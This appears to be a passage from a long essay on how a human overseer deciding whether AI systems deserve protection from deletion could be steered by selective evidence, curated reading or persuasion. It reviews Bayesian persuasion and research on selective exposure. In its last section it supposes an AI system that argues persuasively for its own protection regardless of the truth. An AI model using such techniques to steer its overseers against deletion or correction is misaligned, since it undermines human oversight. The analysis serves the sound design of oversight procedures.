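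The usual rule does apply if Haley knows how good she is at such puzzles. Suppose she solves half of the solvable ones. She will then find a word a quarter of the time and become certain of heads. The rest of the time her confidence in heads should fall to one third, so her average confidence is still 50 per cent. Dorst's argument depends on the reader not knowing how much a failed search should count. An overseer may not know this when she looks for a flaw in an unwelcome argument and can't find one.

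### Steering a judge who knows the method

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that honest evidence can be used to steer an ideal reasoner, even though it can't shift her average belief. In the paper's example, a judge thinks that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows what he chose and why.

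Of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge therefore thinks that an incriminated defendant has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. That leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in the model she convicts when indifferent. She convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

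Now suppose the judge picks the test. If she can have any test, she picks one that reveals the truth, and convicts 30. If she can choose only between the prosecutor's test and its mirror image, she does better with the mirror image, which clears every innocent defendant and catches four in seven of the guilty.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
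| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Mirror image | 17 | 0 | 87 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The prosecutor's evidence leaves the judge no more accurate than she would be with no evidence. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees only that evidence won't leave her worse off. Convictions fall from 60 to 17 when the judge chooses the test instead of the prosecutor, although each test is as reliable about the guilty as the other is about the innocent. The best test for the judge favours acquittal, as she already does.

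The overseer also began 30 per cent confident that the systems deserve protection. A curator with the prosecutor's powers could therefore get a "yes" from her 60 per cent of the time, without lying or hiding his method. She could limit him by requiring more confidence before she says "yes". Her average belief must stay at 30 per cent, so if she requires a confidence of t, he can get a "yes" in at most 0.3 ÷ t of cases. That is 40 per cent of cases if she requires 75 per cent confidence, and 33 per cent if she requires 90.

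The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once the probability of guilt reaches a threshold. If the overseer instead reported her confidence, and the AI responded in exact proportion to it, a curator who wanted the highest average response would gain nothing from choosing the evidence. Both results assume that the curator can't suppress a result once he has it and that the overseer knows how he chose the test. If either assumption fails, he has more room to steer her.

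### Why a rational reader may prefer a friendly source

The judge's preference for a test that leans her way is an example of a more general result. Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice should sometimes engage in selective exposure, even when biased advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself.

A numerical example shows why. Let C be the claim that the systems feel no distress. The overseer assigns C a probability of 0.70, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She can consult one of two advisers. The friendly adviser always says "C" if C is true. If C is false, he says "not C" 40 per cent of the time and "C" the rest of the time. The hostile adviser always says "not C" if C is false. If C is true, he says "C" 40 per cent of the time and "not C" the rest of the time.

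Without advice, she would go with C and be right 70 per cent of the time. If the friendly adviser says "not C", she knows that C is false and changes her decision. This happens in 40 per cent of the cases where she would have been wrong, so her accuracy rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82. If the hostile adviser says "C", she becomes certain of what she already believed. If he says "not C", her belief in C drops to 0.58, still above 0.5. She goes with C either way, so her accuracy stays at 0.70.

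*The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen 2004) explains the point in terms of thresholds. If someone strongly favors one option, an adviser who too readily recommends the alternative is of little use to them, because that recommendation carries little weight. The same recommendation carries more weight when it comes from a like-minded adviser.

To an onlooker, though, the friendly adviser would look like an echo chamber. He says "C" 88 per cent of the time, which raises her belief to about 0.80. The other 12 per cent of the time he says "not C" and her belief falls to zero, so the average stays at 0.70. If she chooses agreeable advice and grows more confident, that doesn't by itself show she has made a mistake. But this adviser is useful because he sometimes disagrees, and she would have no reason to consult a friendly adviser who never said "not C".

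The advantage depends on what she would do without advice, and she would not always act on what she thinks most likely. Suppose that wrongly deleting systems that feel distress is five times as bad as wrongly protecting systems that don't. She should then permit deletion only if she is at least 83 per cent sure of C. At 70 per cent, she protects them. Hearing "C" from the friendly adviser raises her confidence only to 80 per cent, which is still too low to permit deletion, whereas hearing it from the hostile adviser makes her certain. She should now consult the hostile adviser, who leans against her belief, because only he could change her decision.

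The best choice can also depend on how much she can read. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2019) studies a reader who can stop at any time and whose payoff falls with each reading. An example in the paper's 2018 draft has stronger advisers, who find evidence against their own leaning 85 per cent of the time when it exists. Each reading reduces her payoff by one sixteenth of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong decision. A reader who is 70 per cent sure of C should consult the friendly adviser if she can read only once, but start with the hostile one if she can read twice.

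This happens because she expects C to be true, and only the hostile adviser can prove it. He has a 60 per cent chance of doing so in the first reading, and she can then stop. If he doesn't, her belief in C falls to 26 per cent and she takes another reading. She ends up right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent after one friendly reading, and the added accuracy slightly outweighs the burden of the extra reading. The reversal occurs only with fairly strong advisers. With the earlier pair, who disagree with their own side only 40 per cent of the time, she is right 89 per cent of the time after two friendly readings, and at most 82 per cent of the time if she starts with the hostile adviser.

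Che and Mierendorff find that when reading takes little time or effort, readers with moderate beliefs should consult sources that lean against them, while those with more extreme beliefs should consult sources that lean their way. The moderate readers become less sure until they find proof, and they never decide wrongly. The more extreme readers become more confident and sometimes stop too soon. When reading takes more time or effort, everyone who reads at all should choose sources that lean their way. The more harm a mistake would do, the wider the range of beliefs for which an opposing source is best. In the draft, Che and Mierendorff also conjecture that a firm deadline would push readers back towards friendly sources. An overseer with plenty of time and a grave decision therefore has more reason to read opposing sources than a voter the night before an election, at least if conclusive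 evidence can be found.

These advisers make errors at fixed rates, but real ones may adjust what they say to get the decision they want. In a model by Morgan and a co-author (1999), a single biased expert withholds much of what he knows. Adding a second expert with the same bias never helps, while adding one with the opposite bias always does unless both are extremists, in which case their advice is worthless. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find that a leader may even need to dismiss a like-minded adviser to keep a better-informed but more biased one truthful. An overseer's choice of advisers therefore also affects what they are willing to tell her.

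### Forgetting that the source was friendly

The friendly adviser helps only if the overseer remembers that he is friendly. He always says "C" if C is true and says it with probability 0.6 if C is false, so hearing "C" should multiply her odds by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. If she consults three such advisers, whose errors are independent, and all three say "C", her odds should rise from 7:3 to about 10.8:1, a belief of 0.92.

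Now suppose she treats them as even-handed experts who are right 80 per cent of the time. She takes each "C" as four times as likely if C is true as if it is false, and each "not C" as four times as likely if C is false as if it is true. After hearing "C" three times, she is more than 99 per cent sure of it. She thinks her chance of being wrong is about one in 150, when it is about one in twelve. If she permits deletion once she is 95 per cent sure, she will do so after hearing "C" twice, when she should be only 87 per cent sure. A reader who allowed for the advisers' leaning would need to hear it five times.

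She also misses that "not C" is the most informative thing a friendly adviser can say. If two friendly advisers say "C" and a third says "not C", C must be false, because a friendly adviser never says "not C" when C is true. But she counts two votes against one and ends up 90 per cent sure of C.

Reading more can even make a reader less accurate if she forgets that her advisers lean towards her own view, C. After hearing one such adviser, she is right 82 per cent of the time, because a single "not C" is enough to change her mind. After hearing three, she changes her mind only if at least two disagree with her, and she is right about 81 per cent of the time. If she remembered how she had chosen the three, she would be right 94 per cent of the time.

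This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the reader updates correctly. Ahmed and Salow note that the economist John Geanakoplos identified several ways the theorem fails for people who process information badly, including taking signals at face value and forgetting them. The arithmetic also depends on the advisers being independent. If the second and third only repeat what they heard from the first, their agreement adds no evidence and she should stay at 0.80.

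### Misreading the evidence

Even a reader who keeps perfect track of her sources may misread them. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model confirmation bias. A person starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals, each pointing to the true one with probability θ above one half. Once she favours a hypothesis, she has probability q of misreading each signal against it as support. She doesn't know she does this, and otherwise updates perfectly.

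In one experiment, Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same material about the Three Mile Island accident and a false military alert. After reading it, 54 per cent of the supporters became more supportive and 45 per cent of the opponents became more opposed. Only 7 per cent of each group moved the other way.

Interpreting ambiguous evidence in light of what one already believes can sometimes be reasonable. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who reads an unclear exam answer in light of what she knows about the student. She may be right to give a strong student the benefit of the doubt, but she would be wrong to treat the resulting mark as fresh evidence that the student is strong. An overseer makes the same mistake if she reads an ambiguous study as support for "no" because she already leans that way, and then becomes more confident in "no" because of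 that reading.

In the model, people are on average too confident in the hypothesis they favour, although it is still right more often than not. People who have recently switched hypotheses can be underconfident, because they spent a long time misreading evidence for the one they now favour. Suppose an observer knows only how a person counted the signals and that she is biased. When θ is 0.6 and q is 0.5, there is a 27 per cent chance that after 50 signals this observer would bet against the hypothesis she favours.

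More evidence doesn't always help. Suppose that 75 per cent of signals support the true hypothesis (θ = 0.75) and that a person misreads half of the signals that contradict her view (q = 0.5). If she comes to favour the wrong hypothesis, she sees support for it 62.5 per cent of the time, because 25 per cent of signals really do support it and she misreads another 37.5 per cent. She therefore tends to grow more confident. Rabin and Schrag calculate a 13 per cent chance that she ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis, however many signals she receives. This can happen whenever q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which here is one third.

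Weak evidence makes the trap worse. When θ is 0.6, a correctly read signal multiplies the odds by 1.5, like each argument in the running example. Misreading more than one unwelcome signal in six then creates the trap. Suppose the right answer is "yes", but the overseer starts 69 per cent sure of "no", as if she had already read two more signals for "no" than for "yes". If she misreads one unwelcome signal in three, Rabin and Schrag's formula gives a 67 per cent chance that she never escapes, even with unlimited reading. Letting her choose what to read could make this worse, since Rabin and Schrag expect similar results if people overlook unwelcome evidence instead of misreading it.

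They also consider an investor who hires a manager to choose between a safe asset and two risky ones. If the manager has this bias and studies the market long enough, he will become certain which risky asset is better, but he may be wrong. The investor may then prefer to give him no reason to research, even if research costs almost nothing. The designer of a reflection procedure could similarly keep the overseer from reading further, or stop her growing confidence from triggering a drastic action.

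### When an argument changes the question

All of these models use a fixed list of possible facts and a fixed measure of how good each outcome is. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out the prosecutor changing what the judge wants. Good likewise evaluates every choice by the preferences the reasoner has before she looks. Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists breaks this assumption, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that an altruist should read the novel, even if it is free.

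Arguments also differ from the signals in these models. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so a valid argument from premises she accepts can't teach her anything. Human readers learn a great deal from such arguments, for example that two of their firmest convictions conflict. The rule about average beliefs requires them to list all the possible results in advance, but they can't, because they would have to think of an argument themselves to foresee it in enough detail.

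Reading can also replace the question the overseer started with. Suppose she reads a paper that separates distress as a feeling from distress as a state that makes a system try to escape whatever caused it. She gave her 70 per cent in answer to a question that combined the two. She had no earlier belief about either of the two separate questions, so there is no starting point for measuring whether her reading moved her too far.

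## Experiments on what people choose to read and what they avoid

A rational reader can have good reasons to consult sources that share her view, so a lopsided reading list doesn't prove she has made a mistake. Psychologists have mostly studied the simpler question of how lopsided people's lists are when they choose for themselves. Participants first state an opinion, make a decision or report a habit such as smoking. They then see titles or summaries of articles on the same subject, typically half for and half against, and mark the ones they want to read. The researcher counts how many of the chosen articles support each participant's opinion, decision or habit. The experiment often ends before anyone reads the articles.

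In a 1961 study, Adams asked mothers whether genes or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose between speeches defending each position. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that defended their own view.

### How strong the preference is

Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found an average congeniality bias of 0.36 standard deviations. They saw no sign that journals had inflated this figure by rejecting studies that found no bias, and unpublished dissertations showed a larger bias than journal articles.

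*Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others*, the University of Illinois's announcement of the results, converts the average d into 67 per cent agreeing choices and 33 per cent disagreeing ones. That conversion suits experiments where people must choose one of two items. When they can choose several, the same d implies a smaller imbalance. An overseer who picks ten arguments in total from twenty on each side would take about six that agree with her and four that don't. In the running example, this would lower her estimate of the chance that AI systems deserve protection from 30 per cent to 16, whereas a seven-to-three selection would lower it to 8.

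Preferences also varied widely around the average. Some groups strongly preferred material that disagreed with them (d of about −1.5), while one group of smokers preferred material that agreed with them (d above 3).

### What strengthens or weakens it

Hart and colleagues examined what might explain this variation. The table below includes only experiments that compared both levels of a factor, so that other differences between experiments are less likely to distort the result.

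| Factor | Bias when high (d) | Bias when low (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the issue and the person's values | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Quality of the agreeing material | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Personal stakes in the outcome | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The overseer's question is a moral one, so she is likely to show more bias than average. Across all 91 studies, the bias was 0.51 on issues tied to people's values and 0.24 on other issues. A designer also cannot count on the importance of the decision to make her more even-handed, because people with a personal stake in the outcome, such as a prize for the right answer, were about as biased as people without one.

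Participants counted as highly committed if, for example, they had justified their view to an audience or expected to do so. A procedure that makes the overseer announce a provisional verdict before she reads could therefore increase her bias. The evidence on commitment is mixed, though. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of political communication about refugees in Germany, found no general tendency for people with stronger ideologies to read more selectively.

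The designer might also try to choose an open-minded overseer, but the large difference in the table comes from only six groups of closed-minded people and six of open-minded ones. Some of these groups come from a 2005 experiment by Lavine and colleagues, in which people with authoritarian attitudes became more selective after thinking about their own deaths. FORRT's *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Klebba and Winter tested a similar idea in 2024 and did not find the effect.

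People who doubt themselves avoid opposing material more than confident people do. Researchers often varied confidence by falsely telling participants that they were good or bad at forming accurate judgements. Hart and colleagues think that people who expect to lose an argument have more reason to avoid it. If so, an overseer who starts only 70 per cent sure of "no" isn't necessarily more open than one who starts 95 per cent sure. Reassuring her that she can handle a difficult argument may help, as long as it doesn't also make her more attached to her verdict.

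On average, the bias toward agreeing material was smaller after a challenge (0.27) than when participants had received neither challenge nor support (0.38), although dissonance theory predicts that a challenge will push people toward such material. The bias was smallest (0.16) after support. In a 1981 experiment by Frey, participants decided whether to renew a store manager's contract, then read material that either backed or opposed their decision. Those who read backing material then chose slightly more opposing articles than agreeing ones, while those who read opposing material preferred agreeing articles.

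The overseer might therefore choose more evenly after reading a good statement of her own side. However, only 19 groups in the meta-analysis received support first, and the studies that compared the conditions directly showed no benefit.

Social rejection may have a stronger effect than counterarguments. In Hillman's thesis *Miserable But Validated* (2024), people chose between gloomy news that supported their views and cheerful news that contradicted them. They leaned towards the gloomy news, although they expected it to make them feel worse. The preference was stronger among people who learned that others disagreed with them, and among those whom the other players had left out of a computer ball game. An overseer whose colleagues shun her for her views may start to read more narrowly, even if she could have coped with their arguments.

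The preference for material on one's own side reversed, to −0.39, when opposing material was more useful for people's task. In Hillis and Crano's 1973 study on abortion, pro-choice people who had to prepare a pro-life case strongly preferred pro-life material (−1.26). Preparing for a debate can have a similar effect, but in Canon's 1964 experiment it did so only for confident people. Less confident people still leaned slightly towards their own side.

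A designer could use this by asking an overseer who leans towards "no" to write the best case for "yes" before she gives a verdict. This is probably the most promising remedy in the meta-analysis, although the evidence for it comes from just 11 groups. The task would have to reward a good case for "yes". Debaters look up opposing arguments to rebut them, and an overseer who reads that way may find more objections without changing her verdict.

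Limited reading time could make an overseer more selective. Fischer, Jonas and colleagues found in 2005 that people who could take as many articles as they liked showed no preference for those that agreed with their views (−0.20), while people with an upper limit showed a strong one (1.00). In another of their experiments, the bias under a limit was 2.22, but it disappeared when participants were also distracted. This suggests that people chose articles they agreed with deliberately rather than by reflex.

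The number of articles on offer may matter too, but the evidence is weaker. In 2008 Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey reported more bias when people chose from ten articles than when they chose from two. FORRT's *Selective exposure and information quantity* lists two attempts to repeat that work, one of which succeeded.

Together, the factors that Hart and colleagues tied to defending a view or getting the right answer accounted for about a fifth of the variation between groups. A designer who knew them all would still have only a rough idea of what a particular overseer would choose to read.

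### Surroundings, credibility and the wish to be right

Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 early reports in 1965 and doubted that people seek out agreement at all. The laboratory experiments contradicted the idea about as often as they supported it. They accepted that people mostly encounter views they share, but thought this happened because such views are all around them. For example, a churchgoer may hear few arguments for atheism without having avoided any. Freedman and Sears called this "de facto" selective exposure.

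The meta-analysis shows that people given a balanced list tend to choose material they agree with. The University of Illinois declared that this settled the debate, but the meta-analysis can't show how much of the one-sidedness in ordinary life comes from choice, because the researchers had already balanced the lists. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (2023) still treats both people's surroundings and their own choices as causes of polarisation. Wimmer and colleagues add that experimental lists may exaggerate the preference for agreement. In their study, every item concerned migration, whereas readers outside the laboratory can turn to something unrelated.

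A balanced pool of arguments would remove the influence of the overseer's surroundings only if she drew all her reading from it. If her colleagues all think of the systems as tools and she asks them what to read next, she could end up with a one-sided list without rejecting any opposing argument. She would also have to search for things to read, and Leung and Urminsky (2025) show in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people's prior beliefs influence the search terms they use.

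People may also choose material they agree with because they expect it to be better. Someone who believes that AI systems feel no distress will naturally suspect that an article claiming otherwise contains a mistake. She could pick seven articles that agree with her and three that disagree while honestly looking for the ten best.

Two of Frey's 1981 experiments help separate these explanations. He varied whether the articles came from an expert or from someone with no special knowledge. When both sides had experts, participants preferred articles that agreed with them (0.50 and 0.58). When only the opposing side had experts, they showed almost no preference (−0.07 and −0.01). Participants seem to have cared about both agreement and expertise, because they should have switched to the opposing side if they cared only about expertise and stayed with their own if they cared only about agreement.

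People can also show this bias when they have no ideology to defend. Kaanders and colleagues, in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, found that people who controlled what visual information they saw tended to sample more of the option they had already picked. However, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people's preferences did not affect what information they selected. Many participants said they were trying to balance positive and negative information. Participants still judged what they found in favour of the option they preferred, both before and after choosing. If the overseer resembles them, changing who picks her reading would do little to reduce her bias.

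### Choosing one article at a time

Participants who are given a list of titles can see all their options before they choose, which is rare in self-directed inquiry. The overseer would find one article, read it, and then decide what to look for next.

In *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (2001), Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 36 students in Munich whether health insurance should pay for alternative medicine, then offered them 16 articles, half of which supported each student's answer. One group saw all 16 summaries together. The other group saw them in pairs, one for and one against, and read any articles they requested from each pair before seeing the next.

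Students who saw the whole list picked an average of 3.2 supporting articles and 2.4 opposing ones. Those who saw the summaries in pairs picked 5.3 and 2.9, so they chose many more supporting articles without avoiding opposing ones any more than the first group did. If each article were as strong as an argument in the running example, the second group's surplus of 2.4 supporting articles would take an overseer from 70 per cent sure of "no" to about 86 per cent. The first group's surplus of 0.8 would take the overseer to about 76 per cent.

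A second experiment, with 60 students, showed that the bias depended on whether the titles appeared one at a time or all together. Students who saw one title at a time were more biased, whether they read each article immediately or waited until the end. The researchers suspected that each new title reminded students of their own decision and prompted them to compare the two, and that students with a full list compared the articles with one another instead.

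They also tested a different explanation, that people try to be fair but lose track of what they have chosen. Seventeen students chose from eight titles shown one at a time, then saw a sheet with their choices marked and picked from eight more titles shown all together. Knowing what they had chosen did not make them more balanced. Their average surplus of supporting articles was 0.9 in the first round and 1.1 in the second. This suggests that telling an overseer how many arguments she has read from each side may not correct her bias, although 17 students is a very small sample. The students may also have seen nothing wrong with a modest preference for their own side.

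In the last experiment, some students had to rate how credible and persuasive each article seemed, and how competent its author was, before deciding whether to read it. Among students who saw one title at a time, the ratings cut the surplus from 3.1 articles to 1.1, about the same as among students who saw the full list. Much of the drop came from students reading fewer articles. The share of their choices that supported their own view fell only from 71 per cent to 63. An overseer who always reads ten arguments would benefit only from the change in the share.

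Another weakness of these experiments is that only 16 of the 173 students opposed paying for alternative medicine. In two of the experiments, these opponents preferred articles that contradicted them, so both sides preferred articles favourable to alternative medicine. Jonas and colleagues suggest that people who vote to exclude something may feel obliged to hear its defenders. But those articles may simply have been more interesting, which could account for part of the preference for "supporting" articles, though not for the difference between seeing one title at a time and seeing them all. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2001) found that difference again in a follow-up study, *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe*.

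A reflection procedure could easily use the better arrangement by showing the overseer a full list and asking her to judge each item's quality before she picks any. But someone would have to draw up the list, and that curator would decide what she could choose from.

### Psychiatrists who had already made a diagnosis

These experiments used questions with no agreed answer, such as whether insurance should cover alternative medicine, so they don't show whether one-sided reading leads to wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses*, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011) used a medical diagnosis, which can have an agreed answer. They gave 75 psychiatrists a description of a 65-year-old man admitted after an overdose of a sedative. The man had Alzheimer's disease, but the researchers wrote the case so that depression would seem the obvious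 diagnosis, and 97 per cent of the psychiatrists chose depression.

The psychiatrists then saw twelve short summaries, six pointing to each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text of as many as they liked. The summaries were equally persuasive, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression.

On average, the psychiatrists requested more items opposing their first diagnosis (4.6) than supporting it (3.8). Only ten of the 75 requested more supporting than opposing items, and seven of those ten finished with the wrong diagnosis.

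| Psychiatrists' search | Number | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| More supporting items | 10 | 70% |
| Equal numbers | 32 | 47% |
| More opposing items | 33 | 27% |

Among 75 medical students who did the same task, a quarter searched mostly for supporting evidence, and 63 per cent of those got the diagnosis wrong. Misdiagnosis also affected the treatment that psychiatrists recommended. None of those who settled on depression recommended a dementia drug, compared with 93 per cent of those who recognised Alzheimer's.

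The study makes one-sided searching look especially harmful because almost everyone began with the wrong answer. If the first diagnosis had been right, a psychiatrist who read mainly supporting items would probably have correctly kept it. The psychiatrists also chose how to search, so the more careful ones may have both read more widely and reasoned better. The result still shows how an overseer might remain wrong when a correction was available. All the psychiatrists could have read all twelve items, but 41 per cent finished with the wrong diagnosis.

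Professionals may not usually search fairly. In *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*, Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) asked 149 licensed psychologists to rank four possible diagnoses and then choose one of two pieces of information to test the one they had ranked first. Ninety-two per cent chose the confirming piece. In a second study, 131 psychologists made three such choices in a row, and the share choosing the confirming piece fell from 90 per cent on the first choice to 84 per cent on the second and 77 per cent on the third.

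The tasks may explain much of the difference. Neal and colleagues made people choose one item over another, whereas the psychiatrists could request both and on average requested eight of the twelve. An overseer with little time is closer to the psychologists' position. Experience doesn't seem to reliably prevent people from searching for support. Among the psychiatrists, those with less experience were more likely to do so, but the psychologists in the first of these studies had an average of 18 years' experience.

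### Reasons after a moral decision

The overseer's question differs from a diagnosis because no later test can reveal the right answer. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) studied how reasons affect moral decisions. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then considered reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both. The researchers assigned these reasons, so the experiment didn't measure selective exposure, but it did test how much a one-sided set of reasons can affect a decision.

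People who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their original decision whichever reasons they saw, partly because they rated the reasons on their own side more favourably.

If overseers behave in the same way, a curator with a few ordinary arguments will have trouble steering them. Their own one-sided reading will also change their verdicts less than in the running example, where every argument moves the odds by half. But an overseer who starts with the wrong answer will probably keep it even if someone makes sure she reads the other side.

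We can learn little about the effects of months of study from an experiment with a handful of reasons, however. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that teaching people philosophy did change their views on moral controversies, which they explain by the students coming to rely less on intuition. This offers some hope for a long reflection procedure, but it also means that whoever designs the course has some power over the verdict.

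### Turning down free information

In the experiments described so far, people had to choose between items, so they may have read less of one side only because they spent their time on the other. Information avoidance is more revealing because the person turns down information that is free. In their review, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein include investors who check their portfolios less often after the market has fallen. They also cover less obvious methods, such as not paying attention to bad news or conveniently forgetting it. An overseer could open every report on her list and still avoid bad news in these ways.

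Avoiding information can also make selfishness easier. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, another person received $1 if the participant took $6, and $5 if the participant took $5. About three quarters chose the fair split.

In a second version, participants could not see what the other person would get. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 would be better for both people. Participants could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 44 per cent didn't. When the payments were the same as in the basic version, only 6 of 16 participants chose the fair split. Many people who are generous when they can see how their choice affects someone else will also pass up an easy chance to find out.

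*Ignorance by choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of experiments with more than 6,000 people, found that around 40 per cent chose not to learn how their decision would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could remain ignorant than when researchers told them the consequences.

The overseer may be in a similar position. If deleting AI systems saves her organisation money, she can save the money and still avoid guilt by not opening a report on their distress. The simplest remedy is to show her such reports before she asks. She would lose only a little control and could still judge the evidence as she liked.

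Some people will give up a chance at more money to avoid reading an opposing view. In 2017, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl let supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage choose between reading arguments from the other side for a chance to win $10 and reading arguments from their own side for a chance to win $7. About two thirds of each group chose to read their own side. *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* describes a similar test in Spain, where people could read eight arguments against their view on helping refugees for a chance to win €10, or eight that supported it for a chance to win €7.

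Participants gave up a slightly better prize in a draw, which is a smaller sacrifice than three dollars in cash. Lack of time still doesn't easily explain their choice, because both options in the Spanish version involved eight arguments and a question about each. Participants may have expected the other side's arguments to be familiar or irritating. But an overseer who finds opposing arguments irritating will have the same reason to skip them, and no financial incentive to read them.

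### When it is reasonable not to listen

In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel describe several good uses for deliberate ignorance. It can protect people from distress they can do nothing about, preserve the suspense of a novel, or keep a decision fair. For example, an orchestra chooses better when a screen hides who is auditioning. The overseer might similarly prefer not to know which company would profit from her verdict.

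The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), arguing that someone can know a claim is true even after meeting a counterargument they can't find a flaw in. For example, Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and people knew he was wrong long before anyone could say where his arguments failed. Fantl thinks that people who know a conclusion is false sometimes have no duty to approach the argument for it with an open mind.

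This defence doesn't help an overseer who is only 70 per cent sure the answer is "no", because the purpose of the procedure is to find the answer. She might use the defence to dismiss an argument for torturing people, but not an argument for protecting AI systems.

She has a better reason to be wary if whoever presents the argument is extremely persuasive. Suppose an AI system could produce a convincing case for protection 95 per cent of the time if the systems deserved it, and 90 per cent of the time if they didn't. A convincing case from that source would be very weak evidence. It should multiply her odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise her estimate from 30 per cent to 31. If she knows that hearing the case will move her to 60 per cent anyway, she may do better not to hear it. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that she will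 give the evidence its proper weight.

The same reasoning applies to a skilled persuader who argues for "no". The overseer would therefore need to decide whom to exclude based on how persuasive they are and what they want, before she knows which side they will take. If she excludes only the persuaders who disagree with her, she is again choosing her reading by whether it agrees with her. A less drastic precaution would be to have someone else restate the argument plainly. That would protect her from clever delivery, but not from a persuader who had searched thousands of arguments for the one most likely to mislead her.

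## Experiments comparing chosen reading with assigned reading

Most experiments on selective exposure record only which articles people pick, so they don't show whether other articles would have led anyone to a different view. Asking people for their opinions after they read doesn't show this either. Viewers of a conservative television channel hold more conservative opinions than viewers of a liberal one, but many of them held those opinions before they started watching.

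de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, in *Persuading the Enemy*, explain why the two usual kinds of experiment can't separate these causes. If researchers let everyone choose a news story, they can't tell the story's effect from differences between the people who chose it. If they assign stories at random, they learn what a story does on average, but that average includes people who would never have opened it. To find out what choosing does to beliefs, researchers have to decide at random who gets to choose.

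The result also depends on what researchers assign to the people who can't choose. In the running example, the overseer's own seven-to-three selection leaves her at 8 per cent, 22 points lower than a balanced list would. If researchers gave her the reverse of her list, with seven arguments for protection and three against, she would finish at 68 per cent. That 60-point difference would combine the effect of removing her slant with the effect of adding the opposite one. Several of the best-known experiments replace one slanted source with another like this, so they can't show what a balanced list would have done.

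### Search terms that lean

Leung and Urminsky studied how people search for information online, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six subjects, such as whether caffeine is healthy and whether crime would rise, and then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose rated which way each term leaned, such as toward harm ("caffeine health risks") or benefit ("caffeine health benefits").

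Most people wrote neutral search terms. The share that leaned either way ranged from 9 per cent for crime to 34 per cent for the economic effects of the coronavirus. Terms that leaned tended to favour what the person already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, which still accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in how the terms leaned.

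In the four studies that asked, only 5 to 11 per cent of participants said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed. Leaving those people out of the food study lowered the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.31. People may not know or admit why they chose their words, but the result resembles Wason's 2-4-6 task, where people tested only examples that fitted their guess. An overseer who wants the truth could still type "evidence that AI systems lack feelings" because that is the idea she has in mind.

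Search terms that lean towards one answer can have large effects on beliefs. In six further studies, Leung and Urminsky told 1,658 people which of two opposite terms to enter into Google, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 standard deviations on crime rates and by 1.39 on nuclear energy, with the other topics in between. The wording alone didn't seem to be responsible, because beliefs did not differ among 251 people who saw identical results but were told that these came from different search terms.

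The effect extended to behaviour. In a laboratory study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52 per cent took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those who searched for risks. Answers from an early version of ChatGPT also shifted people's views in the direction of their question, by about half a standard deviation on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view.

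But these studies gave people strongly one-sided search terms that most would not have written themselves, so they are better evidence of what one-sided searching can do than of how people's own searches affect them.

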